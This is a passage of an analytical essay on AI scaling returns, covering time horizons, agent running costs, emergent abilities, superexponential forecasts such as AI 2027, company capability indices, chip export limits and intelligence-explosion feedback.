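Because success rates fall so slowly as tasks get longer, a modest rise in success rate corresponds to a large rise in time horizon, so task length would be a very poor stand-in for economic value here. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from 60% to 70%. On the fitted curve, that is equivalent to a roughly 40-fold increase in the length of task a model can do at a given success rate. But if a customer has a hundred equally valuable 90-minute tasks, AI now completes 70 of them instead of 60, which is worth 17% more.

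Mertens and colleagues also looked at model size separately from model age, which comes closer to measuring the effect of hardware. Models with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks and only modestly on long ones. Newer models improved by about the same amount at every length. The large and small models come from different developers, so the comparison isn't a clean test, but it doesn't support the idea that more hardware helps most with long tasks.

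Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 at the minimum acceptable quality if progress continues at the same pace. They call this an upper bound because growth in compute or algorithms could slow. The study covers only tasks where GPT-4 judged that a language model could save time, so these aren't success rates for whole jobs, which also involve choosing the tasks and fitting the results together.

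### Revenue, compute and the premium for better models

Revenue is easier to observe than productivity, and companies like to compare it with compute. The figures Friar gave for OpenAI, where revenue and compute both roughly tripled each year, imply an elasticity of 1.02, but rounding alone makes this estimate imprecise. If the 2023 compute figure of 0.2 gigawatts was really 0.15 or 0.25, the elasticity would be 0.91 or 1.14.

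Gigawatts measure electrical power, not compute. If chips did 40% more operations per watt each year, OpenAI's compute grew almost 19-fold, and the elasticity falls to 0.79.

None of these figures measures the causal effect of compute on revenue, because, as Ord argued, revenue probably determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. Suppose a company's revenue triples every year only because more people hear about it, and it always spends half its revenue on hardware. Its compute would triple too, and the elasticity would be exactly 1 even if the company never used the new hardware. To measure the causal effect, someone would have to give similar companies different amounts of compute for reasons unrelated to their sales.

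Developers' choices between models are a little more informative. In October 2026, The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* reported a weakening link between a model's quality and its use. EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026) gives figures for what appears to be the same estimate. A ten-point rise in measured intelligence is now associated with 20% more developer traffic, down from nearly 69% in late 2025.

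If every ten points multiplies traffic by the same factor, doubling traffic took 13 points in late 2025 and 38 points in October 2026. For a company that values traffic, each doubling of hardware would have to add that many points to double traffic and so reach the break-even multiple of 2.

This could mean that most developers already have a model that is good enough. It could also mean that the price gap between good and excellent models has widened, or that a ten-point gain near the top of the scale is a smaller improvement than a ten-point gain was a year earlier. EconoTimes notes that the estimate is a correlation. It also measures traffic rather than spending, and Vercel's figures show that the two can differ widely.

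### What it costs to run agents

A model that can do longer tasks isn't necessarily cheaper than a person. Toby Ord has asked whether the cost of running agents is rising as fast as the length of the tasks they complete. If both rise at the same rate, the cost of replacing an hour of human work stays the same. If cost rises faster, hiring a person becomes cheaper beyond some task length.

There is a simple reason why it might rise faster. OpenRouter reports that agents call a model many times for one task and may re-read their own earlier work dozens or even hundreds of times. If each step adds k tokens to the record and the model reads the whole record at every step, then after n steps it has read

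k × (1 + 2 + … + n) = k × n(n + 1)/2

tokens. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the cost.

The next table uses invented but plausible numbers. Each step adds 1,000 tokens and replaces one minute of work by a person who costs $60 an hour. Reading a million tokens costs $5, and the table omits the cost of writing tokens.

| Steps | Person | Agent, full price | Agent, re-reading at a tenth of the price | Agent, record limited to 100,000 tokens |
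|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 | $0.28 | $0.03 | $0.28 |
| 100 | $100 | $25 | $2.50 | $25 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $2,500 | $250 | $475 |

At full price, the agent costs 1/36 as much as the person on the shortest task and two and a half times as much on the longest. Providers charge much less for text that the model has already processed, as Demirer and colleagues explain, but this discount only delays the point at which the agent becomes more expensive than the person. Replacing older parts of the record with a summary limits its size, so the cost again grows in proportion to the task's length, but the summary may leave out something the agent needs later.

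Good design can matter as much as hardware. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that better handling of the record and of earlier reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of interactive puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens and no change to the model itself. An analyst who compared cost and performance before and after would find an apparently negative return to compute.

Accuracy is the other large cost. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models how far a company should automate a task when each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. Suppose a task costs $1 million a year in wages. A system that handles 90% of it for $100,000 saves $800,000, while one that handles 99% for $500,000 saves only $490,000, so the company should buy the weaker system and keep some staff.

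Li and colleagues applied their model to computer vision, where AI interprets images. They estimated that individual companies could profitably automate tasks that account for about 11% of the wages paid for work computer vision could affect. The share rises sharply if one system serves the whole economy, because many users then split the development cost. As in the train-once argument, a system too expensive for one company can be worth building for a whole industry, even if it is no more accurate.

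### Revenue, profit, users' benefit and social value

A company can get excellent returns in revenue from its hardware and still lose money. In January 2026, while Friar was presenting OpenAI's growth, SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's loss would more than double that year, to $17 billion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries* also noted that the company was still spending more than it earned. Much of that spending is on capacity for later years, so one year's loss doesn't show that the hardware was a bad investment.

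Much of the value AI creates can go to its users rather than the seller. Suppose AI does a million tasks a year, each of which is worth $10 to the user and costs $1 to run. At first there is only one seller. Then a rival enters with an equally good model. Later, both sellers double their training compute, which raises the value of each task to $12.

| | Price per task | Sellers' revenue | Sellers' profit before training costs | Users' benefit | Combined gain |
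|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller | $2.00 | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | $8.0 million | $9.0 million |
| A rival arrives | $1.10 | $1.1 million | $0.1 million | $8.9 million | $9.0 million |
| Both double training compute | $1.10 | $1.1 million | $0.1 million | $10.9 million | $11.0 million |

When the rival enters, revenue falls by nearly half and profit by 90%, but the combined gain doesn't change. If both sellers then double their training compute, the elasticity is zero for revenue and 0.29 for the combined gain. Both sellers end up worse off because they pay for the extra training, but each would be even worse off if only the other had doubled.

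Free use widens the gap between revenue and benefit. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models, and many of them pay nothing. A student who gets unstuck on homework benefits but brings in perhaps a few cents of advertising revenue.

Constantin (2026), in the *Stanford AI100 report*, summarises a review by a panel of 12 experts, published in November 2026. The panel found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way". It also noted that the chip maker Nvidia accounted for more than 15% of the US stock market's gains in 2025. Hardware can be very profitable for its seller before it pays off for its buyers, because the seller earns revenue from the purchase itself.

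Social value also includes effects on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. The Stanford panel warned that data centres are straining supplies of energy and fresh water, and this strain should be counted even when no AI company pays for it. Lost wages are harder to count. If AI replaces a person who was paid $10 for a task, the user's saving is a gain to society only to the extent that the person then does something else of value. Someone who finds equally useful work the next day has lost little, but someone who stays unemployed for a year has lost much more than the user saved on that task.

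## How to tell one growth curve from another

Once the input and metric are chosen, the quickest way to tell which curve the measurements follow is to plot them on different axes and look for a straight line. Equal distances on an ordinary axis stand for equal amounts, while on a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiples, so 10 is as far from 1 as 100 is from 10.

| Compute axis | Performance axis | What a straight line means | What the slope gives |
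|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Linear growth | Performance added per unit of compute |
| Logarithmic | Ordinary | Logarithmic returns | Points added per tenfold increase |
| Ordinary | Logarithmic | Exponential growth | Percentage growth per unit of compute |
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | Power law | Elasticity |

The axes in the middle two rows make semi-log plots, and those in the last row make a log-log plot. A superexponential curve bends upward on the third row's axes. Charts of progress over time often use these axes with dates in place of compute. A straight line on such a chart means a constant doubling time. METR's chart of time horizons is of this kind, so its slope is a growth rate, not an elasticity.

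Many curves look straight over a short range, so the next step is to fit several curves to the smaller systems only, use each one to predict the larger systems, and compare the errors. A flexible curve can closely match the data used to fit it and still predict the larger systems poorly. The result should be reported with its range, as in "logarithmic from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP", so that other people can check and extend the claim and are less likely to apply it outside that range.

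### Why a power law can pass for a logarithm

Suppose performance really is proportional to C^0.05, as in Ord's reading of the 2020 scaling law. Over a hundredfold range of compute, it rises from 1 to 1.259. A logarithmic curve through the same two end points is

y = 1 + 0.1295 × log₁₀ C.

The table compares the two curves inside that range and beyond it.

| Compute | Power law | Logarithmic curve | Power law compared with logarithmic curve |
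|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | equal |
| 10 | 1.122 | 1.129 | 0.7% lower |
| 100 | 1.259 | 1.259 | equal |
| 1,000 | 1.413 | 1.388 | 1.7% higher |
| 10,000 | 1.585 | 1.518 | 4.4% higher |
| 1,000,000 | 1.995 | 1.777 | 12% higher |

If each measurement has a random error of 2%, an analyst would need about 37 measurements at the midpoint for the 0.7% gap to reach two standard errors, even with the end points known exactly. A high R² doesn't show which curve is right either, because a logarithmic curve fitted to perfect power-law data over this range explains about 99.9% of the variation.

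The algebra explains why the curves are so close:

C^a = e^(a × ln C) = 1 + a × ln C + (a × ln C)²/2 + …

The first two terms are a logarithmic curve. With a = 0.05 and C no more than 100, the third term never exceeds 0.027.

A held-out system would need about 100 times the compute of the largest system in the fit to produce a gap of 4.4%. That is a larger increase in compute than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

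What makes the curves distinguishable is how much performance changes, rather than how much compute does. At the midpoint, the logarithmic curve gives the ordinary average of the two end values, and the power law gives their geometric mean. If performance rises R-fold over the range, the ratio between the two predictions is

(1 + R) / (2√R).

For R = 1.26, this gives the 0.7% gap above. If performance doubles, the gap is 6%. With an elasticity of 0.45, as in Whitfill and colleagues' estimate for time horizons, a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies performance by about 8, and the gap is 59%. A modest number of models can therefore be enough to determine the shape of the curve for time horizons, but would be useless for determining it for loss.

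### S-curves and sudden jumps

Percentage scores also make growth curves hard to tell apart, because different parts of the same S-curve resemble different growth laws. Suppose every doubling of compute doubles the odds of a right answer, starting from a score of 0.8%.

| Doublings the analyst has seen | Scores | Apparent rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0.8%, 1.5%, 3.0%, 5.9% | The score doubles each time |
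| 5 to 9 | 20%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% | The score gains about 15 points each time |
| 10 to 12 | 89%, 94%, 97% | Each gain is little more than half the last |

If compute doubles at regular intervals, the first analyst sees exponential growth over time, the second sees logarithmic returns, and the third sees a limit. Plotted against compute, the first analyst's curve is a power law with an elasticity of 1. It predicts an impossible score of 188% by the eighth doubling, so when a metric is bounded, at least one of the curves being compared should have an upper limit.

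An S-curve can also look like a jump if nobody tests a system on the steep part, a possibility that was central to a dispute about "emergent" abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example was arithmetic with numbers of up to three digits. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the score rose steeply at about 13 billion parameters.

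Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of score had produced many of these jumps. Their argument is easy to reproduce for a ten-token answer, if errors are independent and one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong.

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
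| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

On a test of 100 questions, a model in either of the first two rows would probably get nothing right. Its score would stay at zero while its accuracy per token improved steadily, and then seem to rise suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong tokens, and the jump in performance between small and large models became a smooth improvement. On larger tests, the small models scored above zero. The team also created artificial jumps in image models' performance by scoring them more harshly.

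Wei and colleagues had already suggested that exact matching might hide gradual gains. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the answer isn't a long string of tokens.

Later work supports part of each position. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks performance stayed at the level of guessing until a model's loss fell below a threshold, even when the score gave partial credit. Schaeffer and other colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the particular wrong options, as well as to the right one. So harsh scoring explains many jumps but not all, and removing it doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

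An all-or-nothing score is still appropriate when a partly correct answer is worthless. A bank account number with one wrong digit won't get the money to the right person, and a proof with one false step is invalid. In the table above, the user's benefit does arrive suddenly. The smoother score helps predict when it will arrive, because it changes while the all-or-nothing score is still zero.

### Do the doublings keep getting faster?

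The best-known superexponential forecast, *AI 2027*, is about growth over time. In that scenario, published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last.

There are reasonable arguments that AI time horizons could grow superexponentially. Someone who can run a one-year project may need few extra skills to run a two-year project. People can also work on tasks of almost any length, so an AI system that fully matched them might have an infinite horizon, which a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches.

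In the superexponential version of the forecast behind the scenario, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes d months, then n doublings take

d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10d × (1 − 0.9^n)

months. This never reaches 10d, however large n is. Starting from a doubling time of 4 months, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months, which makes this hyperbolic growth.

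| Months since the start | Growth with a constant 4-month doubling time | Growth if each doubling takes 10% less time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8-fold | 10-fold | 1.3 |
| 24 | 64-fold | 415-fold | 6.5 |
| 36 | 512-fold | 3.8 million-fold | 7,400 |

After a year the forecasts differ by only 30%, far less than the uncertainty about a single model. Cotra's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12. New tasks have reduced the uncertainty somewhat, and METR (2026) reported that the upper limit for the previous model, Opus 4.5, fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Even with better estimates, the curves are hard to tell apart over a year, because an analyst who doesn't know the starting pace can fit a slightly faster exponential through the first and last points that is only about 11% off in the middle.

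This was one of the main criticisms of *AI 2027*. The blogger titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that several very different trajectories fitted METR's data. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, notes that METR's original suggestion of a speed-up in 2024 was based on only six data points.

A few months after the scenario came out, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. These figures fit the steady fall that *AI 2027* would predict, but they also fit a single change of pace late in 2024, because the 2024 figure would then average the old pace and the new one.

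Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried to tell growth curves apart using held-out data. It fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, to each of four metrics: Epoch AI's capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a test in which models write machine learning code. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the results of earlier AI models, measured how well it predicted the next six months of results, then added one more model and repeated the test. It also checked whether dropping any one observation changed which curve performed best.

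Epoch AI found that progress had clearly sped up on three of the four metrics. Across those three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On individual metrics, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted about as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate.

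On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that AI companies haven't focused on in their recent training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

Progress sped up on most of these metrics, but whether it will keep speeding up is much less certain. On METR's metric, the two straight lines imply that the doubling time fell once and then stayed constant, while a hyperbola implies that the time horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. The two fits can give nearly the same predictions for the next six months.

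The way METR measures task length may have exaggerated the change in 2024. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so even steadily improving models would pass through that range quickly and then slow down. GPT-4 was in that range, with a horizon of about 4 minutes. This can't explain why progress has stayed fast, because the best models have been well past 30 minutes since 2025.

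The apparent trend also depends on the required success rate. One reader of *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% horizons had fallen back to their earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model, though from a higher level. The 50% horizons showed no clear slowdown.

### How the forecasts compare with the data

Predictions test a growth curve better than fits to old data do. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The pace from 2019 to 2025 implied less than 20 hours. By November, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but the old pace now looks too slow.

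*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the faster pace of one doubling every 3.5 months would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of companies' compute. That slowdown hadn't happened by November 2026, when the doubling time was about 3.6 months. Newsroom America likewise describes METR's update as showing continued exponential growth on some capabilities, rather than superexponential growth.

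The doubling time alone doesn't refute *AI 2027*, though. Under the 10% rule, the doubling time falls by one month every ten months. If it was 4 months when the scenario appeared, it should have fallen to about 2 months by November 2026, but if it was 5.5 months, it should have fallen to about 3.6, which matches the measurement. The starting value is uncertain. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5.

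The length of the tasks is stronger evidence against the scenario. According to Naam, the scenario's horizons at 80% success are 111 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its internal work and 114 times as long as Google's. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long as those same two horizons. Dividing the first pair of ratios by the second suggests that the scenario's horizons are only about three times too long by METR's standards. The rest of the gap comes from the difference between METR's tasks and ordinary work.

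In the scenario, AI also completes tasks in 2027 that would take people years. Going from a working week to a working year is a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings. With a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would reach a working year around the middle of 2028. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, it would get there around March 2028. Both dates assume a 50% success rate, while the scenario used 80%, so its forecast for task length looks at least a year too early.

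Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now rely less on the time horizon metric. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that people strongly disagree about how superexponential the time horizon is as a function of effective compute, and that this can lead to "vastly different predictions". They added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

The horizon can grow superexponentially as a function of effective compute without growing superexponentially over time. If each doubling of the horizon needed 10% less growth in effective compute than the last, but the growth rate of effective compute also fell by 10% with each doubling, the doubling time would stay constant.

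### The Google and Anthropic indices

In the autumn of 2026, two AI companies' capability indices seemed to follow different growth curves. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's General Capability Index rises in nearly a straight line over time. Google found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

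METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

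Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

Google's straight line doesn't necessarily mean slow progress. If each extra point multiplies task length by a constant factor, as on Ho and colleagues' index, then a constant yearly gain means task length grows exponentially, as in METR's trend. The companies' indices have different units, so their yearly gains aren't comparable. Anthropic's factor of 1.9 is the ratio of two slopes on one index, so it doesn't depend on the index's zero or unit.

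The cause of Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 is disputed. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that the pace of improvement in OpenAI's models doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while the pace for Anthropic's models did not. Anthropic's speed-up might be the same one-off change arriving later. If so, it would be weak evidence that progress will keep accelerating.

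dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reanalysed METR's chart and found that a different shape also fits well. It has a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR's assessment argues against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a steeper slope. This matters for the present question because Mythos replaced Opus as Anthropic's largest family of models, so part of such a jump could be a return to hardware.

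In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. They tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

A simple formula shows why neither index can reveal the return to hardware by itself. Let C be training compute, let A be the gain from better algorithms, and suppose each doubling of effective compute adds b points:

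index = constant + b × log₂(A × C).

The yearly gain is then b times the total number of doublings of A and C that year. A straight line that rises 10 points a year could come from 5 points per doubling and two doublings a year, or from 1 point per doubling and ten doublings a year. The return to hardware would be five times as high in the first case, but the charts would look identical.

The same formula can describe Anthropic's speed-up if we use industry-wide growth rates in place of the company's own. Suppose training compute doubles 2.3 times a year and algorithms add another 1.8 doublings, for a total of 4.1. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast, the total must reach 7.8. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to supply 5.5 doublings a year, about three times as many as before. In this example b stays the same, and so does the return to hardware.

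*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes a similar calculation and estimates that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. If researchers' work and compute for experiments matter about equally, AI would have to increase the amount of research work people do by much more than that. The help would also have to keep growing to maintain the new pace, because each further improvement is harder to find.

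Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply AI has accelerated research 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. *AI 2027* therefore appears to underestimate how much AI speeds up research, although its forecast for task length appears too fast.

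Google or Anthropic could measure b directly by comparing models of different sizes within one family. They could also test the shape of the curve by using the smaller models to predict the largest model's index score.

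## Choosing a metric for the decision at hand

People making different decisions may need different metrics, even if they agree on every measurement. An official who restricts chip exports needs to know whether the restricted developers will catch up, while someone preparing for AI that surpasses people needs to know how suddenly that could happen.

### Whether cheaper developers catch up

The leading AI companies spend more on training every year, and most developers can't afford to do the same. In July 2026, Fogelson and colleagues analysed what happens to a developer whose budget never grows. It still makes progress, because chips and algorithms improve for everyone. After t years, its effective compute is C₀ × a^t and the leader's is C₀ × b^t, where C₀ is the amount they both start with and b > a > 1.

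In the worked example, chips do 1.36 times as many operations per dollar each year, algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient, and the leader triples its spending. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of about 3.8 a year (a) for a developer with constant spending and about 11.4 a year (b) for the leader. If both start with the same effective compute, the leader has about 59,000 times as much after ten years, and the gap keeps widening.

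Even so, the gap in performance may disappear. Suppose performance never falls as compute rises and has a ceiling, such as 100% on a test. Both developers then approach the same ceiling, so the difference in their performance shrinks to zero. Fogelson and colleagues prove this for every bounded metric, however fast the leader's spending grows.

For a metric without a ceiling, the dividing line is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Taking one logarithm gives

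ln(C₀ × a^t) = t × ln a + ln C₀ for the fixed budget, and

ln(C₀ × b^t) = t × ln b + ln C₀ for the leader.

These logarithms move apart by the same amount every year, but their ratio settles at ln b / ln a, which is 1.82 in the example. Taking another logarithm turns that ratio into a difference, so on a log-log axis the gap between the developers approaches ln 1.82, or about 0.6.

The gap in performance is this distance multiplied by the average slope of the performance curve between the two developers. The gap closes only if the slope falls to zero, which happens exactly when performance grows more slowly than log log C. The proof assumes that the slope eventually moves in only one direction, which rules out curves that keep alternating between flat and steep stretches.

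Log log growth is extremely slow because each equal gain requires squaring the compute. A metric that gained one point between 10^12 and 10^24 FLOP would not gain another until 10^48. A metric with logarithmic returns grows faster, so the leader's advantage lasts. That advantage widens by the same number of points each year if returns are logarithmic, and exponentially if they follow a power law. In practice, the main question is whether the metric has a ceiling.

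### One trend, two answers

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's time horizon. They start both developers at GPT-4's level in March 2023 and let the leader's 50% horizon double every seven months. The developer with the fixed budget follows the same path at 0.55 times the speed (1/1.82). The table applies their constants to four dates.

| Date | Leader's horizon | Fixed-budget horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Fixed-budget success on one-hour tasks |
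|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| March 2027 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| March 2031 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |
| March 2035 | 150,000 hours | 250 hours | 99.997% | 99.1% |

The gap in success rate peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and falls below 1 point by 2035. Over the same years, the gap in time horizon grows from less than an hour to more than 75 years of full-time work. Fogelson and colleagues call these stylised estimates rather than forecasts, and horizons have recently doubled much faster than every seven months, so the pattern matters more than the dates.

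Which gap matters depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who work with AI. One has to check the code every few hours and wants it to be right each time, so the cheap model will eventually be good enough. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project and will always prefer the leader's model.

Considering error rates can lead the first engineer to ask the second's question. In 2035, a company that gave each model a million one-hour tasks would get about 8,600 failures from the cheap model and 34 from the leader's. If each failure is expensive, a difference of less than one percentage point in success rate is worth paying for.

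### How long limits on chip exports last

Governments that restrict exports of advanced chips hope that a rival with less compute will remain less capable. Fogelson and colleagues' argument implies that this works indefinitely only for capabilities that matter on an unbounded scale, and that the restriction merely delays the rival when the scale is bounded.

In this example, the developer with the fixed budget takes 1.82t years to match what the leader can do after t years. A capability the leader reaches in four years therefore takes the other developer 3.3 years longer, and one the leader reaches in eight years takes 6.6 years longer. If export limits also kept that developer from getting better chips, it could improve only through better algorithms, and the delays would grow to about 5.5 and 11 years.

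So the official has to decide what the limits are meant to prevent. Some harms depend mainly on crossing a threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. Once a cheap model can do that, it matters little that a leading model could do it better. Chip limits can still be worthwhile, since a delay of a few years may be enough to develop defences, but a policy that relies on the danger staying with a few companies will eventually fail.

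Other harms have no obvious ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues mention the number of targets an attacker can hit, the speed of an attack and the ability to adapt to active defenders. For these, a lasting lead in compute could give attackers or defenders a lasting advantage.

The theorems need to be applied carefully because they describe only what happens eventually, and the gap on a bounded metric widens before it closes. Measurements also can't prove that a metric is unbounded, because a curve with a very high ceiling looks the same as one with no ceiling until performance gets close to it. Finally, compute can't grow exponentially forever. Fogelson and colleagues show that the gap still closes on the same metrics if compute grows only as a power of time, but it takes longer.

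The theorems also don't cover contests in which only rank counts. If a government gives a contract to the company with the best model, a lead of a hundredth of a point is enough to win the whole contract. If the leaders keep their best algorithms secret, other developers improve more slowly, but they still catch up on bounded metrics as long as some progress is shared.

So far, the actual delays have been shorter than the example implies. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that cheaper models with freely available weights have often matched expensive ones in less than a year, perhaps because the cheaper models' developers have had growing budgets too.

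### A human-level system with hardware to spare

How abruptly AI could pass human level depends partly on hardware that already exists. AI Impacts considers a case in which human-like software needs little hardware. If such software did one person's work on a thousandth of its owner's hardware, a single system using all of that hardware would perform 1,000^e times as well, where e is the elasticity of performance with respect to hardware. That is about 22 times as well if e is 0.45, and a million times as well if e is 2.

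The owner could instead run a thousand copies, which can greatly increase total work even if the returns to a bigger system are poor. Total work is the relevant metric for concerns about unemployment. For concerns about an AI that can outwit every human institution, the relevant metric is what the best single system, or a coordinated group of copies, can do.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam doubts that running many agents in parallel makes AI dramatically more capable. If he is right, the total work AI does would grow much more than its peak ability.

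This jump ends when the spare hardware runs out. Progress could then stay fast only if AI helped make better AI.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) examines that feedback, particularly how much additional thinking an AI gets back from the thinking it uses to improve itself through more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms.

He introduces the idea with the first artificial nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks built in Chicago in 1942. Each atom that split released neutrons that split an average of k more atoms. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

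The time each round takes matters as much as k. The reaction was slow because it depended on a small share of neutrons that atoms release with a delay. If immediately released neutrons alone had produced the same k, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, Ord calls the time each trip around the feedback loop takes the generation time. He shows that progress can't become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If it takes three months to design, train and test each new model, there can be only four generations in a year, however much each one improves on the last.

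Yudkowsky sets out three views of k for AI, and each relies on a different kind of output:

- **k below 1.** For most interesting computing tasks, performance rises only as the logarithm of the work put in, so self-improvement soon stalls.
- **k slightly above 1.** The world economy has grown roughly exponentially while clever people reinvested their discoveries, and AI would gradually speed this up. Yudkowsky attributes this rough view to the economist Robin Hanson, without Hanson's confirmation.
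- **k far above 1.** Human ancestors became much more capable without needing exponentially more evolution for each step, and they couldn't redesign their own brains as an AI could.

The outputs are performance on computing tasks, economic growth and real-world mental ability. Evidence about one of these doesn't necessarily transfer to the others.

The argument for k below 1 also depends on an unstated choice of units. Suppose an AI puts in a million units of work and gets back the base-10 logarithm, which is 6. If it adds those 6 units to the original million and tries again, it gets log₁₀ 1,000,006, which is still 6 to five decimal places, so the loop has stalled.

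But this works only if the 6 is an amount of work. If it is a test score, and each point multiplies the work an AI can do by ten, then 6 points correspond to a million units of work, as much as the AI put in. A logarithmic score is therefore compatible with a loop that sustains itself. The same problem affects CITP's suggestion that designing machines may have diminishing returns like those in chess, since returns in chess look quite different when measured in rating points than when measured in odds of winning.

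### Efficiency and capability

Measuring progress in software makes the debate more precise. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that the feedback from automating AI research could overcome diminishing returns to that research. Such arguments usually depend on r, which measures the returns to research on algorithms.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits this measure in two. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. The standard models don't make this distinction, so they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models.

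In Tadepalli's model, the number of human researchers and the compute that runs AI researchers both stay fixed. As in Jones's model of research, slow tasks hold back the rest. Progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough:

1. If only efficiency improves, AI gets through its own tasks faster and faster, but the tasks that only people can do hold everything up.
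2. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same compute has to cover all of them.

For each, Tadepalli calculates a return that has to exceed 1. The return to efficiency is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research inputs, measured by research staff. On a logarithmic scale these are 0.92 and 0.86 a year, which gives

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the 2 that would sustain the next doubling.

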